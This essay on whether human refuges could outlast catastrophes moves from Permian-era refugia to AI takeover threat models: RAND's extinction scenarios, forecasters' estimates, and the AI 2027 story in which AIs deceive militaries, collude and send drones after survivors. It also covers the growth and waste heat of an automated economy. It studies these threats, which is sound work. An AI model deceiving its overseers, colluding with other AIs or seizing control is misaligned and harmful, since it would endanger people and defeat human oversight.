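*Refugium amidst ruins* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible refuge at South Taodonggou, a desert site in north-western China that lay at about 45°N when the crisis began. Rock from around the time of the marine extinction contains 39 fossil tree trunks, almost all of them conifers. Several still have roots running into the ancient soil, so the trees grew there and were not carried in by rivers. The rock above them contains horsetails, a conifer stump, and skeletons of a plant-eater called *Lystrosaurus* and of a reptile-like predator. Peng and colleagues conclude that a varied community lived there within about 75,000 years of the extinction.

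The local climate probably made the difference. Before the crisis, the region had about a metre of rain a year. It then had a period of seasonal drought mild enough for conifers to survive, and later became wetter again. Because the region escaped the droughts and floods that struck elsewhere, its plants kept growing and animals moved in to eat them.

There are several reasons for caution. The pollen evidence for the later vegetation comes from one sample of 140 grains, fewer than half the 300 the researchers aimed to count. Three other samples had too few grains to use. The dates come from a model with margins of error of at least 160,000 years in either direction, about twice the 75,000 years in the claim. The order of the layers is much more certain than the time between them. More than half of the earlier types of spore and pollen are missing from the later sample, though Peng and colleagues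 say most of them reappear elsewhere. A large plant-eater, *Turfanodon*, disappeared even here.

It is also unclear how well events on land match those in the sea. *The base of the Lystrosaurus Assemblage Zone, Karoo Basin* finds that the change to animals such as *Lystrosaurus* in South Africa came before the marine extinction. Live Science's *Refuge from the worst mass extinction in Earth's history discovered fossilized* quotes Robert Gastaldo, a geologist who has worked with one of the discoverers, as calling the event a crisis on land and not an extinction.

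The plant record at South Taodonggou is good evidence that forests at middle latitudes survived the start of the crisis. But it ends about 210,000 years after the extinction, when more than nine tenths of the hot period was still to come, so it can't show that the refugium lasted.

### Conditions for a working refugium

A refuge has to protect against the particular stress that species face. A deep burrow kept out the asteroid's heat pulse, but it would have helped little during five million years of hot summers, because animals must come out to feed. High ground near the equator was cooler during the Permian crisis, but it would not have protected animals from the asteroid's heat, which came from the whole sky.

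Species in a refuge also need energy and food. After the asteroid impact, many survivors probably lived on what earlier plants had left, including litter, rotting wood and seeds. This worked because the food outlasted the darkness, as a bunker's stores would need to. No store of food could have lasted through the Permian crisis, so animals in its refugia depended on plants that kept growing, which required sunlight, rain and soil.

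The area must also be large enough for a lasting population. Woolly mammoths survived on two islands for thousands of years after they died out on the mainland. On St Paul, a small island off Alaska, they died out about 5,600 years ago, probably because rising seas and a drier climate left them short of fresh water. On Wrangel Island, north of Siberia and many times larger, they lasted until about 4,000 years ago. In 2024 Marianne Dehasque and her colleagues used ancient DNA to estimate that the Wrangel herd descended from eight or fewer animals and soon grew to 200 or 300. It stayed at about that size for some 6,000 years despite inbreeding, then died out suddenly for an unknown reason. A single herd of a few hundred animals can evidently last a long time, but it remains at risk of extinction.

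Finally, survivors need a way to return to the areas their species has lost. The plants that outlived the Permian crisis could easily spread their seeds back towards the equator as it cooled, because nearly all the continents had joined into a single landmass. Wrangel Island's mammoths were cut off by the sea and could not have returned to the mainland even if it had become suitable again.

### Survivors that died out later

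Some groups survived a mass extinction and then declined. The palaeontologist David Jablonski calls this "dead clade walking" (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). He found that after four of the five largest extinctions, about 10 to 20 per cent of the surviving marine genera died out in the next geological stage, significantly more than in the stages before the extinction, according to a passage quoted in *Microevolutionary, macroevolutionary, ecological and taxonomical implications of punctuational theories of adaptive evolution*. Lasting environmental damage, new competitors or the small number of species left in each group may explain some of these losses.

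*Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) notes that the number of species left after an extinction is a poor guide to how long a group will then last. Some groups with very few surviving species recovered fast, while others with many never did. Growth soon after the extinction seems to matter more than the number of survivors, which fits the calculations for small human populations.

These delays are very long by human standards, since a geological stage usually lasts millions of years. The multituberculates, rodent-like mammals that outlived the dinosaurs, lasted roughly another 30 million years before they died out, which is too long to count as a failure to recover. The mammoths of Wrangel Island are a closer parallel to people in a refuge, because they did well for hundreds of generations in a place they could not leave.

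### How people compare with the survivors

Human bodies would have been a handicap after the asteroid. At rest, a warm-blooded animal of mass $M$ kilograms uses roughly

$$B = 70\,M^{0.75}$$

kilocalories a day. That is about 1,600 for a person of 65 kg and 12 for an animal of 100 grams, so the food that keeps one person alive would keep about 130 small mammals alive. If food is scarce, a small species can therefore maintain a much larger population on it. Large bodies do have one advantage, because energy use rises more slowly than mass. With the same share of body fat, a person can go about five times as long without food as the small mammal, unless it can slow its metabolism and sleep through the shortage.

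Human populations also recover slowly. Even at the Pitcairn settlers' pace, which is very fast for humans, a group takes more than 70 years to grow tenfold. Rats with enough food can do it within a year, so human survivors would stay dangerously few for much longer than rats would.

Tools and planning make up for much of the disadvantage of being a large animal. A person would need about 440 kg of dry rice to get through two years of darkness, which is more food than any wild animal of our size could collect and keep. Clothes and fires help with cold, and an ordinary basement is deeper than most burrows. People can also store seeds, move to a better place before conditions get worse, and build boats to return later. A well-stocked group far from the crater would probably have survived the impact if it had several more years of food for the cold that followed.

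People might have survived the Permian heat by farming near the poles, but stored supplies would not have helped. The lowest estimate of plant growth at the time is 13 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and a thousandth of that, if people could have eaten it, would have fed about 130 million of them. They would have needed crops suited to the new climate and places cool enough to live in. They would also have had to keep farming for longer than the human species has existed, although after the first few generations this would have been ordinary life.

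Neither event combined the asteroid's reach with the length of the Permian heat. If the lethal heat of the Permian tropics had covered every latitude, no known seed could have survived until it ended. The oldest seeds to sprout without laboratory treatment of their tissue were date stones from the Judean desert, which were about 2,000 years old. Burrowing animals would have starved once the plant litter ran out. Microbes deep in the rock might have survived, but forests and anything that eats them would not have. The fossil record also makes survival look more likely than it is, because people can only study catastrophes that their own ancestors survived. It contains many examples of animals outlasting a temporary catastrophe, and of plants and animals retreating to the less damaged parts of the planet, but none of a large land animal surviving a permanent change that left nowhere on the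 surface where it could live.

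## Could scattered people outlast an attack directed by AI?

Some people would probably survive a single attack directed by an AI, because reaching every isolated group at once would be very hard. Their prospects would be much worse if the AI stayed in control afterwards and could keep looking for them. Past extinctions offer little guidance, since no species that survived one had to escape an enemy trying to wipe it out.

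### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, makes one of the most detailed cases that human extinction would be hard to cause. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought humans "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet" for an AI to wipe out. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

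An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions would miss many people, the fallout could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Crop models also suggest that five island nations could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter.

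A pandemic was a closer call. The researchers thought that one could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached. But even if it killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, more than 800,000 people would be left, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for the AI would be the communities that cut themselves off once they realised what was happening. Suppose that a share $h$ of the world's $N$ people stay isolated, and that a share $s$ of everyone else survives infection. The number of survivors is then

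$$N\,[\,h + (1-h)\,s\,]$$

If one person in 10,000 stays isolated and one in 10,000 of the rest survives a disease, about 820,000 people survive in each group. If the disease were a hundred times less survivable, only about 8,200 of the people it reached would survive, but the number in isolated communities would be unchanged. To kill them too, the AI would need another method, and would have to use it after the collapse of society had begun to cut off its electricity and repairs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report's conclusion that the researchers could not tell whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

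Their third scenario, deliberate heating of the climate, is the exception. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that an amount of these gases weighing less than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The researchers accept that this is a true extinction threat and might disprove the hypothesis, although they found it unclear what part an AI would play.

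If an AI released long-lived greenhouse gases, being scattered would not protect people, because the gases would spread through the whole atmosphere and heat every refuge. Waiting would not help much either, since 82 per cent of a gas that lasted 500 years on average would remain after a century. For anyone living on stores, the change would be permanent. The best protection would be to discover the plan before the release, because the AI would have to run a large chemical industry without inspectors noticing what it was for.

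Vermeer stresses that none of these attacks could happen by accident. That is a fair reading of his three scenarios, but they do not include an AI economy that heats the planet as a side effect of its growth. Vermeer also admits that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The report's findings about each method are therefore more reassuring than findings about a planned series of attacks would be.

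### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Today's systems fall well short of this list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says experts generally agree that current chatbots are not plotting to end the world. It also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by independent scientists, found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios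 adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear. These incidents are a reason to expect the third item on the list sooner than the fourth.

People are already giving AI some control of physical systems. In a 2026 paper, RAND describes governments rapidly building AI into everything from administration to national defence, and expects physical damage from misbehaving AI to become a normal risk. Another RAND paper, on robotics, raises the possibility that a software update could give a hostile AI control of millions of robots. Such access might let an AI do great harm, but the AI would still need people.

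The need for maintenance is probably the largest gap in this scenario. An AI that killed its engineers would face the same problem as the occupants of a sealed refuge, who cannot make their own pumps and computer chips. It would depend on power stations, mines, chip factories and their thousands of suppliers, all of which still employ people. An AI whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone, unless robots could run and repair the whole system.

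### The forecasters' case from remote populations

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They argued in teams and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent.

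The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, which would require all but about one in 1.6 million people to die. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* points out how hard this would be to bring about, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters. But falling below 5,000 is still not literal extinction. If the only survivors were 4,500 people in thirty refuges of 150 each, the tournament would have counted humanity as extinct even if their descendants later repopulated the Earth.

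Many participants doubted that an AI could or would kill so many. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who do not depend on the rest of the world. Another compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, arguing that an AI fighting for control might attack armies and governments but would have no reason to track down villagers who could not threaten it. Several teams also thought the search would take far more resources than it was worth.

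RAND assumed that the AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could, while many of the forecasters doubted that it would make the effort. If both are right, a remote village is protected in two ways. But remoteness protects people much better against a disease than against a search. Villages in the Sahara are far from the nearest city, yet they appear on satellite images, and their inhabitants are not trying to hide. If an AI did try to kill them, their only protection would be the difficulty of the search, which would decrease as the AI built more machines.

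The tournament's superforecasters seem to have taken this danger seriously. They gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 4 per cent for nuclear weapons. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe gives a crude estimate that about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 or 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes. Alexander suggests that the participants ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

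The forecasts also varied with how long people would have to survive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated that if AI that could replace all human labour arrived by 2070, the chance of extinction would be 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The AI experts' estimates rose only from 6 to 7 per cent over the same extra century. The tournament itself ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its estimates are old.

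A later study by the same institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. Their forecasts of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 remained about 20 percentage points apart. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the second question also counts a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Still, many people who expect humanity to be safe from AI this century evidently do not expect that safety to last.

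Some well-known estimates of the danger are much higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, recently put it at 10 to 20 per cent, though he called such numbers wild guesses. Axios explains that some people giving these estimates mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to take over and a few thousand people to survive for a long time.

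### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that an AI could take over without killing everyone, just by showing enough strength to make people stop resisting. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any period it liked. In the comments, a defender of the essay writes that an AI in control would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans.

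The Observatory argues that a population usually gives in long before most of its members are dead. Its main example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That is about one death for every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, whereas RAND's scenarios require everyone to die. The ratio is misleadingly low because it omits the soldiers who died in the earlier fighting, but even several times as many deaths would support the Observatory's argument.

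The example also complicates the Observatory's argument, because Allied armies drove the Germans out of the Netherlands after five years. A human conqueror can run short of money, soldiers or allies. An AI's control might last longer, depending on whether it had rivals and whether its machines could maintain themselves. If it had no rivals, survivors in a refuge could not expect an army to rescue them.

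One commenter complains that the Observatory gives no concrete example of how an AI could kill everyone, and that it changes the subject from extinction to control. The second complaint is only partly fair. RAND set out to study methods of extinction, and its answer to that narrower question can stand. But the main obstacle to extinction that RAND found in the pandemic scenario was the need to reach isolated groups after the attack, and an AI that already ruled the world would have far more time and machinery to reach them. The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three kinds of attack, when a misaligned superintelligence might think of others. This is a reasonable warning against treating the three as a complete list, but it gives no way to estimate how much greater the danger is.

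### Survivors in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might develop, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings. In one, AI takes control before it kills people, and in the other, humans keep control.

In the other, an American company's AI has goals its makers did not intend, but it behaves well enough for politicians and generals to rely on it. Humans lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027. In 2028 the AI reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. It then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up huge AI-run industrial zones to arm faster. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a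 million robots a month, and most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs, by then merged into one, attack only in mid-2030. Most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines", according to a passage quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). By the time it attacks, the AI has everything on RAND's list. It used persuasion to get control of physical systems, and used those to build an economy that no longer needs people, so the attack does not cut off the AI's electricity.

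AI 2027 is presented as one possible future among many. In a note added in November 2025, its writers said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario covers the survivors' fate in half a sentence and doesn't explain how drones would find a submarine in deep water, although navies have spent decades making submarines hard to detect.

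The AI might not have to find a crew hiding at sea, because their food would run out within months. If the AI controlled the coasts, the crew would have to starve or come ashore where it could detect them. People in a private bunker with a year's food would face the same choice a few months later. In this scenario the danger outside has no end date, and the AI's factories would still be growing when people came out.

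Vitalik Buterin, who helped to found the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's fast technical progress for the sake of argument but doubts such a clean victory. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters and sensors. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people to a third of that, and stronger immunity by another factor of 1.5. Together these divide the spread by

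$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Buterin concedes that a war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

Buterin's defence works only if the AI does not control every police force and army, cannot disable their computers, and does not persuade people that they have nothing to fear. In AI 2027, the first condition fails because the two strongest AIs are working together against humans. Buterin's proposals are more convincing as a way to prevent that situation than as a way to survive it. The filters and early warnings he proposes could also give people in refuges time to shut themselves in.

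### One attack or a long search

The difference between surviving an attack and surviving a conqueror becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that 1,000 isolated groups survive the first attack, and that the AI then finds and destroys 5 per cent of the remaining groups each year. If the survivors found no new settlements, the average number left after $t$ years would be

$$1{,}000 \times 0.95^{\,t}$$

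After the first year, 950 groups remain. After a century about six are left, and after two centuries the chance that any remain is only about 3 per cent. Starting with 2,000 groups instead of 1,000 would delay this by less than 14 years. Having many refuges therefore protects very well against a single attack, which may miss some of them, but only delays the loss of the last group if the search never stops.

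The real rate could be much higher or lower than 5 per cent. The last groups would be the best hidden, so the AI might find a smaller share of them each year. But it might also have more drones each year and less land left to search. If it left some regions alone, people there could last indefinitely, and the calculation would not apply to them.

Survivors could also found new groups, and their numbers would grow if they did so faster than the AI destroyed the old ones. The Pitcairn settlers' numbers grew by roughly 3 per cent a year. At that pace, survivors could withstand a search that found 2 per cent of groups a year but not one that found 5 per cent. A growing population would also need farmland, which is much easier to see than a cave.

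RAND's claim that humans are too numerous and dispersed to kill is convincing for a single nuclear war or pandemic, and it is strongest while AI still needs people to run its power stations. It does not hold against gases that make the whole planet too hot, and it is weak against an AI that has secure control and wants everyone dead. The forecasters' argument that remote people are not worth hunting could hold for longer, because it depends on the AI's motives rather than on how well people can hide. But it applies only to people who pose no threat, and AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might ignore them only as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation. Refuges exist partly so that their occupants can rebuild, and under a hostile AI the occupants might have to give that up to stay alive.

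## What would an AI economy that keeps growing do to a refuge's surroundings?

People in a refuge could die from the growth of a hostile AI's industry even if the AI never looked for them. If an AI economy doubled every year or two, it could take most of the world's land within ten to twenty years. With enough fusion power, its heat could make the whole surface unlivable soon afterwards. The danger would increase the longer people waited in the refuge. All this depends on several uncertain claims about what an AI could do and would want.

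### The permanence argument

AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that people in remote places would face the side effects of an AI's industry even if the AI ignored them. It is responding to forecasters who think these people would be safe because an AI would have no reason to hunt them. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius, and a pandemic slows as people become immune, but a technological civilisation can keep spreading until it runs short of matter and energy. It might cover the Earth with data centres, power plants and factories, or take the planet apart for raw materials. It might also cool the surface close to absolute zero, because computers can run more efficiently in the cold.

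The argument depends on four claims: the AI keeps control permanently, more energy and matter would help it with almost any goal it might have, its industry can copy itself without human workers, and nothing makes it stop growing at a level that humans can tolerate. If all four are true, the catastrophe is a permanent transformation, and a refuge that relies on stores or distance can only delay the deaths of the people inside.

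In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the claim about goals by arguing that training gives an AI goals nobody intended, much as evolution favoured people who had children and yet produced people who use contraception. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). A review on Astral Codex Ten describes one of their examples, in which a chatbot trained to keep people talking comes to prefer artificial chat partners, and so would have no use for humans but would always benefit from more data centres.

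The reviewer, Scott Alexander, guesses that the two writers' institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99 per cent. His own estimate of disaster is below 25 per cent. He thinks it is reasonable to object that the case for danger depends on many uncertain assumptions all being true. If the four claims above were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 66 per cent. Multiplying this way probably understates the danger, because an AI that could keep control permanently could probably also run factories.

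Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which almost everyone dies without any AI seizing power. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and become the main customers as well as the main producers. Landowners then find that solar panels earn more than crops. Pollution that harms people but not machines gets worse in some regions. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects. (The robots do kill some violent protesters "as pests", so the story isn't entirely free of intent.)

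If this could happen, the argument doesn't require one AI to have lasting control, because a market in which machines outbid people for land could do the same damage. But this scenario depends on governments letting the price of land decide whether their citizens eat. Many governments already restrict building on farmland and keep grain reserves, and they would have several years of rising food prices in which to act. People who grew their own food on a remote island would outlast people in cities, but this advantage would last only until somebody wanted the island.

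### How fast industry could copy itself

The most detailed estimate of growth comes from Damon Binder, a physicist who studies risks from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, and calculates that the whole system could double about once a year if it put all its output into building more of itself.

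Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one would because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and extra factories would have no workers. Binder calculates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if people consumed half of its output. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. He assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do all human work at a competitive price, which he says current systems are not close to doing.

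The first doublings would be slower, because almost none of the necessary robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in another two.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar starting speed with a simpler calculation. American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI ran the factories better. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, partly because fruit flies multiply in days and rats in about six weeks. This is weak evidence, since animals don't need to build infrastructure such as power stations to reproduce. One of their extrapolations gives a doubling time of less than a second, so the cost trends behind it cannot continue that far. They call the work a rough research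 note.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives a better reason to think growth could speed up. He designs a solar power system to be copied quickly, with very thin panels that need to last only a year. It would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. After allowing for factories and transport, he finds that such a system could double in ten days to a month. The rest of the economy might not keep up, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

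A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds it plausible that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is complex and slow to expand, but doubts that this would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by building more chip factories. He admits he hasn't studied chip-making in detail. A chip shortage could delay growth by several years but would be unlikely to end it.

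### Waste heat and the temperature of the planet

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as waste heat. This heat matters very little today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat could become large after only a few doublings of energy use.

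People use about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, and the Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, according to figures from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1.2 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{13}}\right) \approx 12.6$$

At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 440 years to equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. If energy use doubled every year, this would take 13 years. Nachtrieb and Smith use 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which gives about 60 years. Their estimate assumes that a sector using 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity could keep growing at this rate after becoming most of the economy.

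The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If $P$ is the absorbed sunlight, $Q$ is the waste heat and $T_0$ is the original temperature above absolute zero, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming comes to

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{Q}{P}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

When the waste heat equals the sunlight, the Earth's temperature in kelvin rises by 19 per cent. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18°C), so it would warm by about 48°C. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface at about 288 kelvin, where a 19 per cent rise would be 54°C. The table uses the lower starting temperature.

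| Energy use compared with today | Warming before feedbacks | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if it doubles every two years | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1°C | 116 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 1°C | 233 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 10°C | 349 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 6,000 times | 48°C | 439 years | 25 years | 13 years |

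Binder's slow first doublings would add three or four years to the last column. The oceans would also delay the warming because they heat up slowly. Other effects would increase the warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while a full climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

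Most of the warming would come very late. With yearly doublings, warming would take ten years to reach 10°C and less than three more to reach 48°C. People who judged the danger by the outside temperature would therefore have little warning.

People who shelter for ten years after a nuclear war come out to better conditions than they left, but waiting out a growing AI economy would also leave them with worse ones. Suppose a group with ten years' food closes its doors when an AI economy uses ten times as much energy as people do today. If that energy use doubles every year, it will be about 10,000 times today's level when they come out. More food would only let them stay inside until it was even hotter outside.

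### Land, fuel, water and rock

A solar-powered economy would run out of land before its heat became lethal everywhere. Binder calculates that covering all the land on Earth with his panels would provide about $6 \times 10^{15}$ watts, roughly 300 times today's energy use, which is about eight doublings away. Crops grow on about a tenth of the land, so panels would cover an area as large as all the world's cropland after about five doublings. They might go into deserts first, where there is more sun and less to clear, but three more doublings would cover the rest of the land.

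Burning fossil fuels would heat the planet sooner than waste heat would. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil and gas add up to about a thousand years of energy at today's rate of use. An economy that doubled every year would burn all of it in less than ten years. Burning half would release more than five trillion tonnes of carbon. In 2016, Katarzyna Tokarska and her colleagues estimated that five trillion tonnes would warm the world by 6.4 to 9.5°C. Binder expects concern about the climate to limit the use of these fuels, but an AI whose machines could tolerate the heat would have less reason to limit it, and burning the fuels would let its economy grow faster.

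Soares has suggested that an AI might also use living things as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he gives the figure from memory. This is about right, since land plants hold roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release as much energy as seven or eight days of sunlight on the land. So an AI with solar panels would gain only about a week's energy by burning every forest, and it would be more likely to clear them for the land underneath.

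Factories and data centres could also use up the fresh water. Removing $10^{15}$ watts of heat, 50 times today's energy use, by evaporation would take about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly three times what people now take from all rivers, lakes and wells. Machines near the coast could use seawater instead, but an underground refuge that relied on a well might lose its supply.

Digging would probably be the last of these dangers to reach most refuges. Covering all the land with Binder's panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and miners move some 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper. They would have to move about 390 cubic kilometres of rock, equal to a layer less than 3 mm thick over all the land. After ten more doublings, that layer would be nearly 3 metres thick. Digging could reach a refuge in an old mine, such as Hanson proposed, much sooner, because the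 ground around it probably contains ore.

### Physical limits on the growth

Solar power can add much less heat than fusion or coal, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected and the panels absorb. Balbi and Lingam calculate that for each watt the panels take in, the extra heat is

$$\frac{A - A_s}{1 - A_s}$$

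where $A$ is the share of sunlight the planet reflects and $A_s$ is the share the panels reflect. If these are 30 and 10 per cent, the answer is 0.22 watts.

That figure assumes perfect panels. Panels that turn only a fifth of the absorbed light into electricity add 1.1 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which is no better than fusion. The same panels would add only 0.1 watts over a dark forest that reflects 12 per cent of the light. Covering all the land with panels would leave nowhere to farm. It would warm the planet by about 5°C in Balbi and Lingam's model, and probably by less in reality, because clouds keep much of the sunlight from reaching the ground. Solar power on land therefore couldn't produce the 48°C of warming by itself.

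An economy would need fusion, or power beamed down from space, to release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. In ordinary reactors, the uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith count would supply today's total energy use for only nine years. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion, to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs for about four million years. But nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, and Binder calls fusion speculative and expects such large plants to be slow to build. There is therefore less reason to expect extreme heat than the loss of land, which requires only solar panels and robots.

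Mineral shortages might also slow the growth. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about five times today's energy use, and tin would become scarce at about 50 times. Binder thinks builders could get iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. His figures suggest that the world's identified copper would be enough for about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ watts, with panels on less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would run short only when panels covered most of it. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables, and miners often find more ore when prices rise. Even if a copper shortage stopped the growth, people would have lost an area about three times as large as today's cropland to panels.

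### Reasons an AI might stop

Economists have long argued that an economy can become more valuable without using more energy, for example by making better goods from the same materials. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that past improvements in productivity could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2 per cent a year. This is a good reason to doubt that human energy use must grow until the planet overheats. It is less reassuring about an AI that can build its own workers, because Binder's economy grows by making more machines, without needing better ones.

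Another reader of Part 1 asks who would buy everything produced by an economy that doubled so quickly, if humans stayed in control. The replies mention arms races and rulers who want to remake the world, either of which could use up any amount of output. If humans had lost control, factories could supply one another. An AI with a modest goal, such as looking after one building, might still build more machines to protect it, but at some point more machines would add little safety. The claim that more resources help with almost any goal is therefore plausible for small amounts but less certain for a whole planet's resources.

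Heat might give an AI its own reason to slow down. In the economic model of *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025), waste heat damages production, and growth can last only if something is done about the heat. But machines can tolerate much more heat than people can. A power station that turns heat into work at 600 kelvin has a theoretical maximum efficiency of

$$1 - \frac{288}{600} = 52\%$$

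when its surroundings are at today's average temperature. If they were 48°C hotter, the maximum would fall to 44 per cent. An AI would lose some power and have to spend more on cooling, but it would have little reason to stop where people could still live.

Binder expects competition between AIs or countries to keep the growth going, because a country that kept doubling its industry every year for two years after its rival stopped would have four times its rival's production. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he similarly explains why competition makes restraint unstable. Rivals could still end the growth by destroying one another's factories or by agreeing to limits, but an agreement would have to cover everyone able to build self-copying factories, and a single cheat could soon overtake the rest. Rivals would therefore help people in refuges mainly if the strongest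 of them wanted to keep Earth habitable and could force the others to comply.

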